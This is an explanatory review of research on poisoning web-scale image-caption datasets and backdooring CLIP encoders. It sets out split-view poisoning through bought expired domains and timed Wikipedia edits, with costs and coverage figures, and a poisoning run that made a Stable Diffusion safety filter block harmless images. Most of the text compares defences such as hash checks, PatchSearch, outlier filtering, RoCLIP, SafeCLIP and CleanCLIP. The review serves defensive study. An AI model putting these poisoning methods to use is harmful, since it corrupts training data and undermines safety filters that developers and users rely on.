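Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an attacker could be certain of getting poisons into a dataset, instead of posting pictures and hoping that a scraper finds them. Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits how maintainers publish large image collections. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, maintainers release a list of links with captions instead of the pictures, and each trainer downloads the pictures separately. A picture can change between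 the day the maintainer collected it and the day the trainer downloads it.

An attacker can buy domain names that their owners have let lapse and then control what the old links return, without breaking into a website. The published list already contains the captions, so the attacker can replace only the pictures.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and found lapsed domains in all of them. They then calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control with a budget of $1,000. Four of the results are:

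| Dataset | Pairs | Share on lapsed domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Approximate number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year by buying expired domains that the datasets linked to. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were exposed too. Controlling 0.1% of COYO-700M would have cost $1,000 on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the links and some domains had expired in that time.

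The attack affects only trainers who download the pictures after the purchase. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They returned an error instead of a picture, so they poisoned nothing. Even with strict rules for what counted as a download of the whole dataset, they recorded at least 10 downloads a month for LAION-400M and 29 for Conceptual Captions. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the datasets.

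### A test on 400 million pairs

An attacker who cannot write captions has to find existing ones that name the desired class. Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes, each named in at least 1,000 captions on domains for sale, at a total cost of no more than $1,000. For each class, they replaced 1,000 of the original pictures with a single unrelated image in their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained one CLIP model on the altered data, and its zero-shot classifier assigned six of the ten unrelated images to the desired class.

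In the same training run, Carlini and colleagues attacked a filter that blocks unsafe output from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of a list of unsafe concepts. They paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions labeled unsafe in the dataset. The filter then blocked about nine of the ten.

This experiment is much closer in size to real pretraining than the earlier ones, but it doesn't settle the question of dilution. The 1,000 poisons for each target image made up 0.00025% of the data. That is 2.5 times the share, and over 300 times the number, with which Carlini and Terzis had succeeded 40% of the time on Conceptual Captions. 1,000 poisons were enough for most targets, but Carlini and colleagues tried no other number, so this may be far more than necessary. They also didn't test a backdoor.

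The question matters less for this kind of attacker because the images are so cheap. On LAION-400M, $60 a year would have bought about 40,000 images, as many as a backdoor would need under the constant-share hypothesis. Captions are a tighter limit than price, since most of those images would have captions describing something other than the desired class. For a rare class, there may be too few images with suitable captions for sale at any price.

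### Snapshots at predictable times

The second method, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and instead publishes a full copy twice a month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying follows a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes.

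A malicious Wikipedia edit has to be made shortly before the article is copied, since editors may revert an earlier one. Using 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimate that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect edit limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures. The method threatens text models most directly, although some image datasets also link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

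### Checking the files

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The trainer recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes, including Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

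The check discards a lot of data. Of the original 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who rejected every mismatch would discard over 60% of the available pictures, including any that had only been resized or re-encoded. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a picture that matches it. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

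Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewers are right that these checks were a well-known remedy, but using them means losing data, which gives trainers a reason not to.

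Hashes also protect only against changes made after collection. If an attacker posts a poisoned picture before the maintainer collects it, the published hash will match the poisoned picture.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from a briefly visible edit. Wikipedia could instead hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

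### Quality filters and the search for real attacks

Makers of image-caption datasets often filter out poor pairs. LAION-400M kept only pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model scored as similar. Such a filter can't stop split-view poisoning if it runs before the attacker changes the picture. A trainer could run it again after downloading, which would probably remove many of the mismatched pairs in the 400-million test, where one unrelated image appeared under captions about a subject such as apples. Carlini and colleagues do not describe a second filtering step in their experiment, so its effect is unknown.

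An attacker could also use poisoned images that match their captions. Noisy Alignment planted a backdoor in CLIP with pictures that contained a trigger and showed the class named in their captions. A filter that compares pictures with captions is unlikely to reject a photograph of a dog with a small patch if the caption is about a dog. Carlini and Terzis argue that an attacker can always evade near-duplicate removal too, because a detector that recognises altered copies is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples.

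Trainers could also accept a pair only if it appears on many independent websites. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for general web crawls, where no trusted original exists to compare against. The attacker would then have to control many sites, but the trainer would lose every picture that appears only once.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, using downloads from 2022, but about 180 million of its pictures had changed since release and they checked only a sample of a few thousand domains by hand. The search could not have detected an attacker who posted poisoned pictures before the maintainers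 collected the links, or one who had owned the website all along.

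## Detecting and removing backdoors in pretrained encoders

If a trainer suspects that a dataset contains poisoned images that hash checks cannot detect, they can search for those images, train in a way that resists them, or repair the encoder afterwards. Researchers had developed methods for all three in supervised classifiers, but many rely on labels or output classes, which an encoder does not have.

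Activation Clustering splits the embeddings of each class into two groups and treats the class as poisoned if the groups differ greatly in size. Tejankar and colleagues point out that this cannot work without classes. Neural Cleanse searches a trained classifier for a small patch that sends images to a given class and repeats the search for every class, but an encoder has no list of classes to search through.

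Anti-Backdoor Learning looks more promising because it tracks only the training loss. Supervised networks learn triggers quickly, so the examples with the lowest loss are suspect. In contrastive training, though, the loss on a pair also depends on which other pairs are in the batch. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tried the method on CLIP models trained on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them (0.05%) poisoned. The method found 65% of the poisoned pairs when they combined a trigger patch with a false caption, but only 3 of the 1,500 when the captions correctly named the attacker's target class. The backdoors still worked on at least 88% of test images containing the trigger.

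Other methods transfer unreliably. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that leaves the network's output unchanged. In supervised networks, this part is unusually small for poisoned images because the trigger alone determines the output. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that it was unusually large in CLIP, so they reversed the test. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Against a patch trigger, the reversed test reached 97% with a ResNet-50 image encoder but only 8% with a vision transformer, where it usually scored clean pairs higher than poisoned ones.

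### Searching for a patch

PatchSearch, from Tejankar and colleagues, replaces the missing classes with clusters. It needs no labels and no clean images:

1. The trainer pretrains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with K-means.
2. For a given image, the trainer treats the cluster centres as the weights of a classifier. Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image most influence a classifier's output, then picks out the most influential window of 60 × 60 pixels.
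3. The trainer pastes this window on 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the first image's cluster. The count is the image's poison score.
4. Using the windows from the 20 highest-scoring images, the trainer teaches a small second network to recognise the trigger, deletes every image that this network flags, and pretrains again on the rest.

Pasting a dog's face on a picture of an ambulance seldom moves the picture to a cluster of dogs, but pasting a trigger on it often moves it to another cluster. Since very few images are poisoned, the search runs in rounds. Each round scores two random images from every remaining cluster and drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores. The search scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second, 1,125 in the third, and so on, for a total of about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100.

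Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on their reproduction of the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, with about 650 poisoned images (0.5%). The second network found 98% or more of the poisons, and roughly half of the images it flagged were clean. They also tried i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop of another picture on each training image and trains the encoder to match the result to both pictures in proportion to their areas. The table gives the share of triggered images from other classes that a linear probe assigned to the desired class, with accuracy on clean images in brackets:

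| Encoder | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 14.2% (50.0%) | 2.5% (55.4%) | 0.8% (49.7%) | 0.6% (55.3%) |
| BYOL | 42.0% (66.5%) | 7.4% (67.0%) | 0.7% (66.4%) | 0.5% (66.8%) |
| MoCo v3 (vision transformer) | 34.5% (70.6%) | 4.9% (75.6%) | 0.8% (70.2%) | 0.4% (75.2%) |

The content of the pasted crops matters. With Rottweiler as the target class, i-CutMix cut false positives from 1,412 to 268, but pasting black boxes or random noise instead resulted in 1,333 and 1,480, respectively. Tejankar and colleagues suggest that crops of real images force the encoder to use the whole image instead of one small region.

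A weak backdoor was harder to find than a strong one. PatchSearch could not detect the attack when run with MoCo v2, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned MoCo v2's training data using the more vulnerable MoCo v3 encoder. A trainer should therefore search with an encoder that is easy to attack, even if the final encoder is a different kind.

The trainer does not know in advance whether the data is poisoned, so PatchSearch may be run on clean data. In that case, it discarded about 6,000 images and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 69.2%, a modest loss for a precaution. The trainer also doesn't know the trigger's size, and PatchSearch works badly with a window of the wrong size. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several window sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their mean. In their tests, this size also found the most poisoned images.

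PatchSearch also weakens the case for switching to masked autoencoders, which had resisted the attack without any defence. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, a MoCo v3 encoder protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix classified 78% of clean images correctly and gave 17 false positives on triggered images. The unprotected masked autoencoder classified 66% correctly and gave 98 false positives. With 10% of the labels, the two were almost equally accurate. But PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the image, so it isn't guaranteed to work against patterns like CTRL's that cover the whole image.

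### Isolated embeddings

Huang and colleagues look for poisoned image-caption pairs by how isolated they are in feature space. After training CLIP on the suspect data, they draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and measure the distance $d_k(q)$ from each image's embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$. The neighbours can be images or captions. A standard outlier score compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours, $N_k(q)$:

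$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If an image's sixteenth neighbour is at a distance of 0.9, and each of its neighbours has its own sixteenth neighbour at 0.3, the score is 3. An image that is as tightly surrounded as its neighbours scores 1. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the number of dimensions in which the data vary locally, because density falls faster with distance when there are more dimensions. In four dimensions, the score of 3 becomes 81.

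Poisons count as isolated because the batch is small, even though a backdoor gives all triggered images similar embeddings. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs that Huang and colleagues could still download from Conceptual Captions, most batches contain no poison and very few contain two. A poison's nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore clean images, which are far away. At a rate of 10% (about 230,000 pairs), each batch holds around 200 poisons. These are each other's neighbours, so the AUC of the standard score fell to 63%. Raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to almost 100%.

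For a patch at the 0.01% rate, DAO had an AUC of 99.86% with a ResNet-50. At that AUC, an average of about 3,200 clean pairs, or 0.14% of the 2.3 million, still score higher than any given poison, and there are only 230 poisons. The trainer therefore has to discard many clean pairs to be safe. Removing 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack, while other triggers required removing 5% to 10%.

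Discarding some clean pairs does little harm at this scale. After Huang and colleagues removed 10% of the pairs and retrained, the patch's success rate in zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Some of the discarded pairs were useless anyway, such as "this image is no longer available" notices paired with the original picture's caption. Finding the pairs to remove took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, compared with 11 hours for Cognitive Distillation, although both methods first need a trained model.

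Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer. When the attacker put the patch only on pictures whose captions already named the desired class, DAO's AUC was 97% with a ResNet-50 and 71% with the transformer. The attack succeeded on only 19% of images with the transformer, so the backdoor may again have been harder to detect because it was weak. Huang and colleagues recommend filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains.

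### Training around mismatched captions

Filtering requires the trainer to pretrain twice. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) introduce RoCLIP, a method meant to make a single training run safe. They observed that early in training, the similarity between image and caption grows more slowly for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions and, in every third pass through the data, matches each image with the closest caption in the pool instead of its own. An image of a ship with a false caption about basketball will then usually be paired with a caption about ships. RoCLIP also crops and recolours the images and varies the wording of the captions.

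In tests on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a model trained the ordinary way assigned 15 of 16 target images to the attacker's chosen classes, while a model trained with RoCLIP assigned 2. RoCLIP also cut the success rate of a backdoor planted with 150 patched images (0.015% of the pairs) from 78% to 0% on triggered test images. It made linear probes more accurate on most datasets but lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%.

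The pool may not account for all of the protection. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, 90 of which (0.09%) carried the trigger, cropping, recolouring and rewording without the pool cut the backdoor's success rate from 42% to 0.3%, while the pool alone cut it to 0.7%. Adding the pool to the other changes stopped the remaining targeted attacks but lowered a linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 67%.

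A year later, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, introduced SafeCLIP, which keeps suspicious pairs apart from the start:

1. For five passes, the trainer trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Ships gather with ships, and captions about basketball with one another.
2. In one pass at a very low learning rate, the ordinary CLIP loss roughly aligns images with captions. A ship paired with a caption about basketball is still far from it.
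3. The trainer sorts the pairs by similarity, fitting two bell curves to the distribution. Pairs that belong to the upper curve with a probability above 90% form the safe set.
4. Training continues with the CLIP loss on the safe set only. The other images and captions still train their own encoders separately, and the safe set grows by 1% of the data after each pass.

When SafeCLIP was trained on a million pairs, its safe set at first contained 11% of the data and almost none of the poisons. In the main test on 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 94% to 0% and that of four backdoors from 58–100% to at most 0.3%. The attacks poisoned 0.05% (1,500) or 0.15% (4,500) of the pairs. Average accuracy on clean images across ten datasets was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

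RoCLIP lost 8 to 10 percentage points of accuracy in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues had set it to use the caption pool in every second pass, to withstand the larger number of poisons. They also trained it for only 24 passes through the data instead of 48, because longer training made attacks on it more successful. The shorter training probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues later tested both methods against their own filter on Conceptual Captions. The table gives attack success rates in zero-shot classification, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder:

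| Attack | Poisoned pairs | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Outlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 230 (0.01%) | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, captions already naming the class | 1,600 (0.07%) | 95% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Photo filter that changes the colours | 2,300 (0.1%) | 79% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
| Faint picture laid over the image | 2,300 (0.1%) | 76% | 51% | 54% | 0.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 2,300 (0.1%) | 84% | 13% | 9% | 0.5% |
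| One target image | 230 (0.01%) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Ordinary training, SafeCLIP and the filter all gave about 16% to 18% accuracy on clean images, while RoCLIP gave 12% to 15%. When Huang and colleagues added a self-supervised loss to the retraining after filtering, the success rate of every attack in the table fell to 0.3% or less.

This is the most direct comparison of the CLIP defences, but it comes from the developers of one of them. It also contradicts Yang and colleagues, who found that SafeCLIP stopped both the targeted attack and the overlaid picture. The targeted result is weak evidence because Huang and colleagues attacked a single image, so the success rate could only be 0% or 100%. The disagreement over the overlaid picture is harder to explain, since that attack's success rate was 54% in Huang and colleagues' paper and 0.3% in Yang and colleagues'. SafeCLIP's success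 against it may depend on details of the trigger or the training that neither paper isolates.

### Searching a finished encoder

Someone who downloads an encoder usually cannot inspect or filter its training data, but they can search the encoder for a trigger. The search is similar to Neural Cleanse but uses embeddings instead of classes. It looks for a patch that gives many unrelated images nearly the same embedding, and penalises the patch's size. In a clean encoder, a patch would have to cover much of an image to override the image's content, so a small patch that does this suggests a backdoor.

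The search relies on a compact trigger and a strong backdoor. BadEncoder has both, but Saha and colleagues' backdoor in MoCo v2 is weak, CTRL's trigger is not compact, and DRUPE hides the similarity the search is meant to detect.

Huang and colleagues used a related search to test whether repeated pictures in Conceptual Captions acted as a backdoor. Their filter had found 798 similar pictures (0.03% of the data), all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." Nobody appears to have planted them, but repeating a picture with the same caption is much like inserting a backdoor. They searched for a pattern that would pull any image's embedding towards this caption. The pattern they found in their own model worked on 92% of ImageNet test images when pasted onto them. A pattern recovered from a public model trained on a related dataset of 12 million pairs worked on 99%.

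As a control, they searched for patterns that would make the model classify images as great white sharks, and the two they found worked on 45% and 13% of images. The comparison is biased towards the cake pattern because its search started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the shark searches started from random noise. A recognisable cake might also match a caption about cakes in a model without a backdoor. The result makes an accidental backdoor plausible, but a control that started from a picture of a shark would have been more convincing.

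### Repairing a poisoned encoder

Saha and colleagues published a repair along with their attack. The trainer teaches a new encoder, the student, to imitate the poisoned one on clean, unlabelled images. An encoder doesn't output class probabilities, so the student copies similarities between images instead. For each image, the method measures how similar the poisoned encoder's representation is to those of a random set of other images, then converts these similarities into probabilities that the student learns to reproduce. If the poisoned encoder places a photograph of a terrier close to other dogs and far from trucks, the student learns to do the same. None of the images contains the trigger, so the student sees no examples of the poisoned encoder's response to it.

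They tested this on MoCo v2 with about 1,300 poisoned images (1% of ImageNet-100). Tejankar and colleagues later ran PatchSearch in the same setting. False positives are out of 4,950 triggered images:

| Defence | Clean images needed | Accuracy, clean images | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | about 32,000 (25% of the dataset) | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | about 13,000 (10%) | 38.3% | 45 |
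| Distillation | about 6,000 (5%) | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | none | 49.4% | 50 |

Distillation almost removed the backdoor even with a small set of clean images, but the student lost accuracy because it had too few examples to learn the rest of the encoder's behavior. PatchSearch was about as effective against the backdoor and lost almost no accuracy, but it requires the original training data and a second pretraining run, while distillation requires only the poisoned encoder and the clean images.

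CleanCLIP repairs a poisoned image-caption model by fine-tuning it on clean pairs. It uses the sum of the ordinary CLIP loss and a self-supervised loss that trains each encoder on views of its own inputs. In the poisoned model, the trigger moves an image's embedding far from that of the unaltered image and towards the caption for the attacker's target class. The self-supervised loss weakens the link between the trigger and that class because it trains the image encoder on the content of images, without using captions.

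Bansal and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together by fine-tuning a backdoored model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. The model had been trained on 3 million pairs with 1,500 patched images (0.05%). The CLIP loss alone left the attack success rate at 99.8%. The self-supervised loss alone cut it to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.1% to 13.1% because the images and captions became misaligned. Using both losses cut the attack success rate to 10.5% and kept accuracy at 18.1%.

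When the combination was used to pretrain on the poisoned data itself, the patch still succeeded on 91% of images, so the clean pairs are essential. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch was the hardest trigger to remove, although it is the easiest to see. It succeeded on 53% of images after the repair, compared with 6% for a faint overlaid picture and 0.2% for a warping trigger. Clean pairs from other collections also worked, but accuracy fell to about 15%.

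They also tried the repair on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. They planted a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them (0.3%) poisoned, then repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The repair reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57.0%. A backdoor added in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining, so this is only partial evidence that the repair works on a model of that size.

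A user with enough labelled images can weaken a backdoor further by fine-tuning the encoder. After Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, all four backdoors they tested succeeded 0.2% of the time or less. Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned MoCo v3 on only about 1,300 labelled images, and the patch still worked on 14% of images. The attacks and encoders differ, but the amount of labelled data is a likely reason for the gap. Fine-tuning also adapts the encoder to one task, so someone who needs several classifiers has to store a separate copy of it for each.

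### Clean data, scale and new attacks

Distillation and CleanCLIP rely on the trainer to recognise clean data. Bansal and colleagues took their clean pairs from Conceptual Captions and assumed that their copy, downloaded in January 2022, was free of poison. Huang and colleagues later found the 798 birthday cake images in the same collection. A trainer could avoid the problem by photographing or licensing the clean set, but a set large enough to preserve accuracy would be expensive. PatchSearch, the outlier filter, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP need no clean data, but they can't help someone who has only the finished encoder.

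Most of the tests used about 127,000 images or at most 3 million pairs. Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on 12 million pairs and report similar results. At web scale, many more clean pairs would resemble poisons. If 300 poisons were enough for a backdoor among 400 million pairs, and a detector kept its AUC of 99.86%, about 560,000 clean pairs would on average score higher than a given poison. A trainer with so much data might still accept discarding a few million pairs to remove 300, but no one could check them all by hand to confirm an attack.

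Attackers can also read about these defences, and newer attacks reportedly survive some of them. Defenders have tried to anticipate adaptive attacks. PatchSearch still cut false positives from 1,997 to 42 against Tejankar and colleagues' version of the attack with five triggers per image. Yang and colleagues attacked RoCLIP with pairs from similar categories, such as an image of a dog with a caption about cats, and report that the defence held up.

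The SafeCLIP paper considered an attacker who exploits the defence's separate training on images by giving truthful captions to pictures poisoned with Saha and colleagues' method. The sorting step put 94.5% of these pictures outside the safe set, and the backdoor never worked with a linear probe. That test used at most 1,500 poisoned pictures among a million pairs (0.15%), less than a third of the rate in Saha and colleagues' main experiments. At that rate, the attack might have failed even without a defence.
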